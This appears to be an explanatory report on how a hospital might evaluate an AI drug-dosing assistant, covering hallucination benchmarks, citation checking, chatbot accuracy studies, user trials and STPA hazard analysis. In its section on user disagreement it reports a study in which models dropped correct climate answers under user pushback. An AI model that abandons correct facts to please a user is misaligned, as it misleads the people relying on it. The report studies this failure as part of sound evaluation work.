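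Kalai and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They had each model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed, and they counted a disagreement as "I don't know". For Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71 to 61 per cent of questions, while wrong answers fell from about 28 to about 9 per cent. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the model would lose ten points. The method does not replace external verification, because it misses mistakes that the model makes in both answers.

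### A benchmark that separates knowledge from guessing

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the *AA-Omniscience* test around this problem for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are told that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly.

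Another model marks each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). With N questions in all, the test reports three figures:

- accuracy = c / N
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so a rate of 70 per cent does not mean that 70 per cent of the model's answers are false. The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent.

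In the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and an index of 46. The index is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. It did not correctly answer 32 per cent of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 22 out of 32, or about 69 per cent.

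Google's Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer far more often. It has the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If its accuracy is x per cent, then x − 0.11 × (100 − x) = 54, so x is about 59.

| Percentage of all questions, unless stated | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 5 |
| Declined or partly right | about 10 | about 37 |
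| Hallucination rate | about 69 | 11 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers that were right or wrong | about 24 | about 7 |
| Index (points) | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but its definite answers are more than three times as likely to be false. Raising the penalty for false answers to 3 points would widen the gap in their scores, with the same answers earning Claude Fable 5.1 about 2 points per hundred questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. However, either model might decline to answer more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

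Neither result predicts how often a model would be wrong on a ward, because the questions are deliberately hard and most have nothing to do with drugs. The published score for Claude Fable 5 also partly reflects the system around the model, because Anthropic's software can send questions flagged by its safety filters to a different model. This happened in about 8 per cent of tasks when Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its main set of tests on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so a hospital should check which version it would be buying.

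A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows anything, either. On the earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong, however few it gets right.

### How quickly the figures have changed

When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8. GPT-5 had slightly higher accuracy, at 39 per cent against Claude's 36, but its hallucination rate was 81 per cent.

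Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead on the benchmark, with a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, as The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy before testing the later model. But Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both editions, and its rate fell only from 72.6 to about 69 per cent, which suggests that most of the drop between the two Gemini models came from changes in the models rather than in the questions.

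OpenAI's models also improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Claude Fable 5 but guessed more often, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two changes cancelled out in the index.

These results support Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucination depends heavily on developers' choices. They also mean a hospital cannot assume that a newer or more capable version will guess less.

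### Why a confident answer is weak evidence

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent should be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred outputs.

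Users seldom see those probabilities. They see prose that sounds much the same whether or not its facts are true, because a model learns fluent English from almost every document but may have learned a given fact from none. Precise detail is no more reliable a sign of truth. When asked about Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three popular models each gave a specific title and year. One said it was from Harvard in 2005, but Kalai finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Right-or-wrong marking encourages this precision, since "30 September" might earn a point where "some time in autumn" would not.

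A confidence figure printed beside an answer helps only if someone has compared such figures with results. Otherwise, "95 per cent confident" is just more generated text. Even good calibration is not enough, because a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, an extreme case given by Kalai and colleagues. Its answers are still wrong, so a tired nurse who ignores the warning gets a wrong dose.

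In their first paper, Kalai and colleagues propose a more useful property called behavioural calibration. The assessor sets several probability thresholds and checks whether, at each one, the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines when it isn't. This tests what the model does, so the assessor doesn't need to trust the confidence the model reports.

### What makes something a source

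Third, De Mijolla and colleagues claimed that nobody should rely on a language model as their only source of information. Errors are one reason, but there would be others even if errors were very rare.

Suppose a nurse looks up a dose in the hospital's drug guide. The guide names its publisher and usually cites the evidence behind the recommendation. The entry is dated, so she can tell whether it came out before last month's safety warning. A colleague who opens the same edition will find the same words. If the entry is wrong, an editor is responsible for correcting it and the publisher is accountable for the error.

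When a model recalls a drug dose from training, nobody can normally say which documents the answer came from, because the model's weights combine traces of a great many. The training data may have included both old and new editions of a guide. The answer can change when a nurse asks again or when the developer updates the model. The developer may be responsible for the product in general, but no editor has approved that particular answer.

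The theory of hallucination has a related gap. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* builds on a framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that framework is anything that appears in the documents a model is meant to imitate. The framework has no separate concept of truth. If those documents still give a dose that doctors have abandoned, a model can recommend it for a patient without hallucinating in this sense.

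A guide can also be wrong, even with an editor, but having one makes the mistakes easier to find and correct. A product that searches documents and cites them can offer some of the same advantages if the cited passage supports the answer.

### The comparison with human experts

Human experts make mistakes too, and models now outscore them on many tests, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows. Without a model, the hospital's nurse may have to rely on her own memory or a busy doctor's if no pharmacist is available at three in the morning.

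This is a good reason not to demand perfection from the assistant, but a weaker reason to trust what the model recalls, because a careful pharmacist doesn't dispense an unfamiliar drug from memory. She looks it up, and if she is still unsure, she says so or calls someone. A test that compares a model's recall with hers measures something she would avoid relying on at work. A fair test would compare the whole assistant, including its documents, with the ways the nurse gets answers now, using the same questions.

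Models that score highly on general tests can also fall short at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. The tasks came from a research organisation, so the results don't show how well the models would do in a hospital, but they are a reason to test models on the hospital's own work before relying on a general score.

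If the assistant then makes fewer and less serious errors than the staff do now, the hospital has a strong case for using it. The assistant should still show nurses the passage in the guide so that they can catch some of the remaining errors.

### What to measure before approval

The best questions are ones nurses have asked, for instance those in the pharmacy's record of calls. The assessor should add some that have no good answer, such as the dose of a drug that doesn't exist or a question that leaves out the patient's age. A model that always guesses will get all of these wrong, and a test made only of answerable questions would not show that it guesses.

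Pharmacists should mark the answers, because language models used as markers sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. They should record each answer as right, partly right, wrong or declined. They should also note how much harm a wrong answer could do, whereas AA-Omniscience gives a tenfold overdose the same penalty as a wrong date. From these records the hospital can calculate the share of all questions that produced a wrong answer, and the share of definite answers that were wrong. It needs both figures because a model that rarely answers can do well on the first and badly on the second.

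Average error rates hide how much worse models do on rare facts. Imagine a trial in which an assistant gets 5 of 900 questions on common drugs wrong and 15 of 100 on rare drugs. Its overall error rate is 2 per cent, but its error rate on rare drugs is 15 per cent. General rankings can mislead in a similar way. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first overall but Grok 4 first on health.

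The assessor should ask the questions both with and without the hospital's documents available. The run without them shows what a nurse would get when the search fails. The assessor should also ask each question several times, in the different words that nurses use, to find answers that change between attempts.

The hospital should choose its thresholds before it sees the results, and check whether the assistant's refusals rise and its errors fall as the threshold goes up. It should also count the refusals, because if the assistant declines a third of the questions, the pharmacist on call will have to answer them, and there may be only one on a night shift.

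## Testing answers that cite sources and answers in the hands of users

The hospital gave its assistant a drug guide so that nurses would not depend on the model's memory. An answer that names a page in the guide is easier to check. It can still be wrong, because the software may have found the wrong page or the model may have misread the right one. Even a correct answer won't help the patient if the nurse left an essential fact out of her question.

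### How an answer gets its citation

Suppose a nurse asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a three-year-old. The assistant answers in five steps:

1. The software takes her question and may reword it as a search query.
2. A search program compares the query with the hospital's documents, which it has already cut into passages.
3. The software copies the best few matches into the model's context.
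4. The model writes an answer, drawing on those passages and on whatever it learned in training.
5. The model adds a reference to a passage as it writes, or a separate program attaches one to the finished answer.

Many search programs turn each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They do the same with the query, and score each passage by

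similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q and d are the lists for the query and the passage, q · d multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. A score near 1 means that the two texts are closely related, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common.

A passage can resemble a question without answering it. The adult dosing passage for the same antibiotic may score almost as high as the children's passage, or higher if the program cut the children's table in half. The formula also doesn't account for dates, so if the pharmacists leave last year's edition in the folder, its passages will score about as well as the current ones.

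The model can also give a wrong answer when the right passage is in its context. The guide might give a daily total to be split into three doses, and the model might present that total as a single dose. A nurse who opens the page will find the same number there and may feel reassured. In other cases the model recalls a dose from training, and the software then adds a working link to a page that mentions the drug but played no part in producing the answer.

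An assessor can separate search errors from writing errors by recording, for each test question, whether the search returned a passage that contains the answer. Imagine a test of 400 questions in which the search succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The model answers correctly in 95 per cent of those cases, and in 40 per cent of the cases where the search failed. The overall share of right answers is

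0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895

so the assistant gets 42 questions wrong, 24 of them after a failed search. A perfect search would cut the errors to about 20. A model that never misread a passage would leave 24, so repairing the search would help slightly more. The test also produces 16 answers that are right even though the search failed. Whatever page the assistant cites for those, it can't be the source of the dose.

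The hospital controls its own folder of documents, but consumer chatbots search the open web. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, whether a chatbot gives the correct polling place depends on whether its most recently stored copy of a page is correct. A search may also return a rewritten news story that omits a disputed detail. Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several repeated the misinformation even after the charity had published articles about it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools would ideally use a curated and verified database instead of the whole internet.

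### Whether the source supports the claim

Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a study of how seven AI products answered questions before the November 2026 midterm elections. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, counted 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers, or about ten per answer, which is more than most voters would open.

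When researchers asked about attacks on a candidate, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 per cent, and the share going to local news rose to 31 per cent. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that, in a separate test, ChatGPT and Google's AI led voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

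Counts like these describe where the links lead, and someone still has to open the pages to find out whether they support the text. In the hospital, a pharmacist could split each answer into separate claims, read the cited passage, and record whether it supports the claim fully, supports part of it, contradicts it or never mentions it. Two figures come out of this work:

- claim support = claims that a cited passage fully supports / all claims
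- citation precision = citations that fully support their claim / all citations

Suppose 200 answers contain 600 claims. Of these, 500 carry one citation each, and 450 of the citations support their claims. Citation precision is 90 per cent (450 of 500), but claim support is only 75 per cent (450 of 600). A supplier could truthfully advertise the 90 per cent figure even though a quarter of the claims nurses read had no supporting citation.

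Neither figure measures whether an answer is correct, because an outdated edition of the guide can fully support an outdated dose. The pharmacist therefore also has to grade each answer against the current guide.

Reading passages is slow, so the hospital might want another model to do it, but models often make mistakes on a similar task. In a study by UNESCO and University College London, models had to judge whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim about the climate. The strongest systems were right 71 to 77 per cent of the time, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), although the best models scored 88 to 96 per cent on textbook questions. Matching a dose to a line in a drug guide may be easier than judging climate evidence. Pharmacists can test this by marking a few hundred citations themselves and comparing their marks with the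 model's.

### Error rates in finished products

Researchers in the midterm study took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, so they tested what voters type. The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. A hospital likewise needs to count both the answers that contain errors and those that could mislead someone into a harmful mistake.

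Accuracy varied more by product than by question. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated.

Two of the companies responded, NPR reported in November 2026. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This objection concerns the system around the model, and it is relevant because results from the developer interface may not describe the product that voters use. The nonprofit answered it directly, saying that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. It didn't dispute the October figures in its reply, but the improvements may have made them out of date.

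For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, which showed how the answers changed over time. They marked answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. Several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

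With only 22 questions, the benchmark can't give a precise error rate for questions about British public life. Its value comes from repeated testing, since a single day of tests would not have shown that an answer was right on Monday but wrong the Sunday before. A mistake much like the one about the four nations could happen in a hospital, where intensive care may follow a protocol that would be dangerous on a general ward.

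Saturn, a British firm that supplies AI to financial advisers, found much higher error rates in a test of money questions. It put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, and left one retired model out of its main results. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports an average failure rate of 57 per cent. Saturn marked strictly, failing any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline, and it has a commercial interest in finding general chatbots unreliable.

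More than half of the failures were omissions or otherwise incomplete answers. Fabricated rules made up 6.1 per cent of failures, or about 3.5 per cent of all answers, and out-of-date rules about 1.3 per cent. Someone who reads that chatbots are wrong 57 per cent of the time could easily imagine worse errors than these. Strict marking would still suit the hospital, because an answer that gives the right dose but omits the warning about kidney failure can kill a patient.

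The firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare and other news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error.

| Reported by | What the researchers tested | What they counted as a failure | Failures, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
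| Gardner | Seven products on how to vote, October 2026 | A stated fact that was wrong or outdated | 13.9 |
| Bloomberg Government | Four chatbots on elections, published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36 |
| Randall | 17 models on personal finance, published September 2026 | Any required item wrong or missing | 57 |

These figures differ because the products, questions, marking and dates all differed, so a hospital can't use any of them as an estimate of its own error rate.

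Results also vary by language. In the midterm study, 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. In the climate study, five models averaged 88.6 per cent accuracy in English and 78.3 per cent in Swahili. A hospital whose nurses sometimes type in another language should test the assistant in that language.

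### What happens when the user disagrees

Most tests stop after one answer, but users may continue the conversation. For example, an agency nurse who remembers a higher dose from her last hospital might reply that she thinks the assistant is mistaken.

The UNESCO study also tested whether models keep to correct answers when users dispute them. Its full programme covered up to 33 models, nine datasets and 13 languages (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, 2026). For this test, researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Global Issues reports that every model gave way, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models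 Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026).

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. This figure excludes answers that never changed, so it isn't the rate at which a model reverses itself when someone objects.

Because the researchers disputed only correct answers, a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect result. Such a model would be dangerous on a ward, where the nurse may be right, for example because she knows that the patient has lost weight since the clinic last recorded it. The hospital should therefore dispute both right and wrong answers, and record how often the assistant keeps a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one. The hospital should also check whether the assistant goes back to the passage in the guide when a nurse objects, since the passage settles the disagreement better than insistence from either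 side.

### Why a good model may not help its user

The strongest evidence that a model's knowledge may not reach its user comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and gave each participant one of ten everyday medical scenarios. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the scenarios included a sudden severe headache and chest pain during pregnancy.

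On their own, the models named the relevant conditions in the scenarios far more often than people using the same models did. Bean and colleagues concluded that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. Suppose a scenario describes a headache that reached full strength within seconds. A model that reads the whole scenario has that detail, but a participant who types "bad headache, what should I take?" has left out the fact that makes it an emergency, and may not know that it matters.

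The trial doesn't predict how nurses would do. Its participants were members of the public who weren't ill, and the models were older than those a hospital could buy now. A newer model might ask how fast the headache came on. But the researchers found that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations failed to predict the trouble that real people had, so a supplier can't use them to show that the problem has gone away.

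Real users can also do better with an assistant. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested BallotBot, a chatbot for questions about ballot measures, against a traditional printed voter guide. On in-depth questions, voters with the chatbot were 18 per cent more accurate than those with the guide and took 10 per cent less time. A chatbot may help most with such questions, which required the control group to read further into the guide. The hospital faces a similar choice between having nurses search a drug guide themselves and having them ask an assistant about it.

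Results from simulated medical cases can differ greatly from those of the Oxford trial. In a Microsoft study, MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built around language models, beat physicians on simulated cases. This is good evidence that software around a model can produce strong diagnostic reasoning, but a hospital would need broader evidence to decide whether to use such a system.

Part of the work is already done in a simulated case, because whoever wrote it has chosen the facts, stated them clearly and recorded the right diagnosis. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or hide it out of embarrassment. The blood sample may get lost, and a nurse may be called away by an alarm after reading half of the model's answer. Someone also has to decide that a real case is worth asking the model about.

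Simulations differ in how much of this they include. *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for psychiatric interviews, requires the interviewer to draw information out of a simulated patient. It compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts. On five objective measures of clinical competence, trainees beat the best medical-specific model by an average of 27 percentage points, and experts beat it by 37. The best models matched or exceeded the experts on expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but were weaker at conducting the interview. Psychiatry depends heavily on interviewing, so the result may not carry over to other specialties. Even so, the meaning of a claim that AI beats doctors in simulation depends on what the simulation required them to do.

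### A trial with nurses on the ward

The hospital should test the product that nurses will use, on a ward computer, with the same model version, documents and login. Two users of the same chatbot may get different answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research on this, though the researchers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Running part of the trial from several nurses' accounts would reveal any differences.

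Pharmacists should decide on the right answers before the trial and write the date and edition of the guide beside each one. Some questions should be about doses that changed in the latest edition. If the assistant gives the old dose, the pharmacists can check whether the search returned an old document or the model failed to use a new one. Repeating a small set of these questions every day for several weeks, as Full Fact did, would catch answers that change from day to day.

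Nurses should receive a description of a patient instead of a ready-made question. Each nurse then decides what to ask, so the trial can detect the kind of missing details that caused trouble at Oxford. The group should include agency nurses on their first shifts, and some cases should arrive while the nurse is busy.

To compare the assistant with current practice, the hospital could randomly assign nurses either to use it or to work as they do now, with the drug guide and a phone call to the pharmacist. The pharmacists would grade each nurse's final written dose without knowing which method produced it, and record how long the nurse took to reach it.

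An assistant might get 95 of 100 cases right when an assessor types in the full description, while nurses using it get 85 right and nurses working as they do now get 88. The difference of three cases could easily be chance in a trial this small, but the hospital would have no evidence that the assistant helps, despite its score of 95 with the assessor. The stored conversations would then show why nurses using the assistant got ten fewer cases right than the assessor did. If nurses left out the patient's weight, the assistant could ask for it. If they read only the first line of each answer, the dose and its warning should both be in that line. If they accepted wrong answers because a page number made them look official, the screen could show the cited passage. After any of these changes, the hospital should run the trial again with nurses who haven't seen the cases.

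## Listing the hazards and setting a required level of safety

A trial on the ward can measure how often nurses end up with the wrong dose, but the hospital first has to decide which failures to look for and how many it can accept. Aviation has had more trouble with these decisions than with testing. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. Investigators have instead traced the accidents to requirements that did not address every hazard. Before the 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

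Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards before they cause accidents. Analysts using older methods mostly look at what happens when a part fails. STPA starts with the harm and works back to the decisions that could lead to it, so it also covers accidents in which every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more. Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, so a buyer should treat that record with some caution. STPA also works on products already in service, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out, so it suits a hospital buying a finished assistant.

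### Losses, hazards and constraints

The analysts first name the losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The hospital's main loss is a patient's death or injury. The hospital could add others, such as a leak of private records.

They then name the hazards. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Two matter most here:

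- H1: A nurse has a wrong dose for the patient in front of her.
- H2: A nurse has no dose when the patient needs the drug.

"The model hallucinates" is only one cause of H1, so it doesn't belong on this list. Analysts who started from it might never think of other causes, such as an outdated weight in the patient's record. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which doesn't identify a condition that someone could prevent.

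Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that the system must satisfy. H1 becomes "a nurse must not have a wrong dose for the patient in front of her". Analysts can add a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if a nurse has a wrong dose, someone must detect it before she gives the drug". They choose the specific check later, because choosing now could make them overlook a better one.

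### Who controls what

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. In the hospital it might contain these entries:

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | The model, by updating it | Complaints and usage data from customers |
| Pharmacists | The assistant, by changing its instructions, documents and dose limits | Stored conversations |
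| Assistant | The information a nurse works from, by showing a dose or declining | The nurse's question and the patient's record |
| Checking program | The assistant's answers, by passing or blocking them | The dose in each answer |
| Nurse | The patient's treatment, by giving or withholding a drug | The patient's condition |

Just drawing the structure can expose flaws. The pharmacists read conversations but never learn what happened to the patient, so they can't tell an answer that injured someone from any other. The checking program receives the dose but not the patient's current weight, which is why it passed an overdose for the patient who had lost weight.

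The diagram doesn't assume that anyone obeys. A nurse can ignore the assistant, and sometimes she should.

### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

The analysts then take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four types of unsafe control action and state that the list is provably complete. Applied to the assistant's main action, showing a dose, they produce entries like these:

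| Type | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | In an emergency, the assistant shows no dose because the checking program has blocked a correct one (H2) | If the assistant shows no dose, the nurse must be able to get one elsewhere within five minutes |
| Given when harmful | The assistant shows an adult dose when the patient is a child (H1) | The assistant must not show an adult dose for a child |
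| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant shows a dose before the lookup tool has returned the patient's kidney function (H1) | If a dose depends on kidney function, the assistant must have a current result before showing it |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The answer breaks off before its warning, or stays on the screen after the nurse has turned to another patient (H1) | A dose must appear with its full warning, and only while the nurse is treating the patient it is for |

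Every entry in the hazard list needs a context. The assistant is supposed to show doses, but showing an adult dose is dangerous when the patient is a child.

The last row includes a hazard that arises even though the model answers correctly. A nurse asks for a painkiller dose for the man in bed 4, and the assistant correctly shows 10 milligrams. An alarm calls her away. She returns to treat the frail woman in bed 5, who should have 2.5 milligrams, but the screen still shows 10. A pharmacist reviewing the stored conversation would mark the answer correct, and a more accurate model would have given the same answer.

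A check can also create a hazard. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software built on machine learning and gives an example of an unsafe control action in which output validation suppresses correct answers. In the first row of the table, if the hospital tightened its dose limits to prevent more wrong answers, it would also block more unusual doses that were right.

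Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. Often the controller acts on incorrect or incomplete information. The software on the Mars Polar Lander shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres up because it registered false signals from the unfolding legs as a landing. The hospital's assistant might show an adult dose for a child because the nurse hadn't opened the child's record or because the lookup tool returned the previous patient's age, and these two causes need different remedies.

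### From severity and frequency to a requirement

STPA is a worst-case analysis and doesn't estimate how often the worst case will happen. Leveson and Thomas object to methods that assign failure probabilities to software and people, because neither fails at random the way a worn part does. A hospital can still count the harmful errors in a large sample of answers. That frequency is meaningful as long as the system and the mix of questions stay the same.

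Engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that if the severity is fixed, limiting the risk means setting a maximum frequency. For the hospital, the calculation is

r = H / (N · q)

where r is the highest acceptable rate of harmful errors, H is the number of injuries a year that the hospital would tolerate, N is the number of answers a year, and q is the chance that a harmful error injures the patient once it has reached a nurse.

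Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers a year. The pharmacists estimate that one harmful error in 20 would cause an injury, because nurses would notice some and patients would tolerate others. The hospital decides it can accept one injury every two years, so H is 0.5. Then r is 0.5 / (100,000 × 0.05), or 0.0001, so at most 1 in 10,000 answers may be a harmful error that reaches a nurse.

More severe harm requires a stricter limit. Suppose the hospital sets a separate limit for errors that would kill half the patients affected, and accepts one such death in 100 years. The same formula then gives a limit of 1 in 5 million.

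Nobody can calculate H from engineering data alone. The hospital should know how many patients its current methods injure, but people may not accept a machine that is only somewhat better. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it would still be a disaster if Germany's annual road deaths fell from roughly 3,200 to 320 but driverless cars caused all 320.

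The requirement applies to answers after the checks have acted on them, so the model may make more errors than the requirement allows if the checks stop enough of them. It covers only wrong answers, which excludes a correct dose left on the screen for the wrong patient and a correct dose that the program blocked. The hospital needs separate limits for these, such as a maximum time a nurse may wait for a dose.

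### Why testing alone seldom proves the figure

Suppose that the true rate of harmful errors is p and that each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harmful errors in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 / n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. A run of 1,000 questions without a failure shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 333. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 tests with no harmful errors. If a pharmacist takes two minutes to mark each answer, marking them all will take 1,000 hours.

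An assistant that only just meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test by giving 30,000 clean answers. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 74 per cent, so a supplier needs a product roughly ten times better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. The hospital could plan from the start to allow one failure, but it would then need about 47,000 tests.

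Bloomfield and Rushby add that, besides running enough tests, testers must draw the cases at random from real use and judge every result correctly. Three hundred questions, each reworded 100 times, are not 30,000 independent tests. Rare cases need far more tests. If 1 per cent of questions concern children with kidney failure, 30,000 tests include only about 300 of them, and finding no errors in those 300 shows only that the error rate for those children is probably below 1 in 100.

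The hospital could collect its 30,000 answers in under four months of normal use, with a pharmacist reading each one before a nurse acts on it. The stricter limit of 1 in 5 million would require 15 million clean answers, which would take 150 years to collect at the same rate.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that engineers often cannot build software that meets the strictest reliability requirements, and more often cannot demonstrate that they have done so. Littlewood and Strigini later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that the paper grew out of requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours in some safety-critical systems. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has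 only about an even chance of running for another n hours without one.

Those odds can improve if engineers already have strong reasons to believe that a system contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours without a failure can then support a prediction of about 10n more. Aircraft makers get those reasons by examining how the software works. The hospital could do the same for its checking program, which is a short piece of code and a table, but nobody understands the model's workings well enough to do it there.

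### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the hospital is using the same system it tested. Once the developer updates the model, the 30,000 clean answers came from a version that is no longer in use. Engineers who change ordinary software can often identify the affected parts and retest those. But an update that improves a language model's conversation might also change how it reads a dosing table, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights.

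If the developer updates the model every two months, the assistant gives about 16,700 answers between updates. Even if none contains a harmful error, they support an upper bound on the error rate of only about 1 in 5,600, and the count restarts with the next update. The hospital would never prove that the assistant meets its requirement by counting answers from one version at a time.

Repeating a small set of questions after each update helps less than it seems to. Suppose an update raises the assistant's rate of harmful errors fivefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. The assistant would still answer a fresh sample of 1,000 questions without a harmful error about 61 per cent of the time, so the hospital would probably miss the change. A sample of that size can still catch a disastrous update. To support the stronger claim, the hospital needs either a contract that keeps one version available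 long enough to test and use it, or evidence about its checks that doesn't depend on the model's version.

The hospital's own changes count too. A new edition of the drug guide or a reworded system prompt can also alter the answers.

### Language models as hazard analysts

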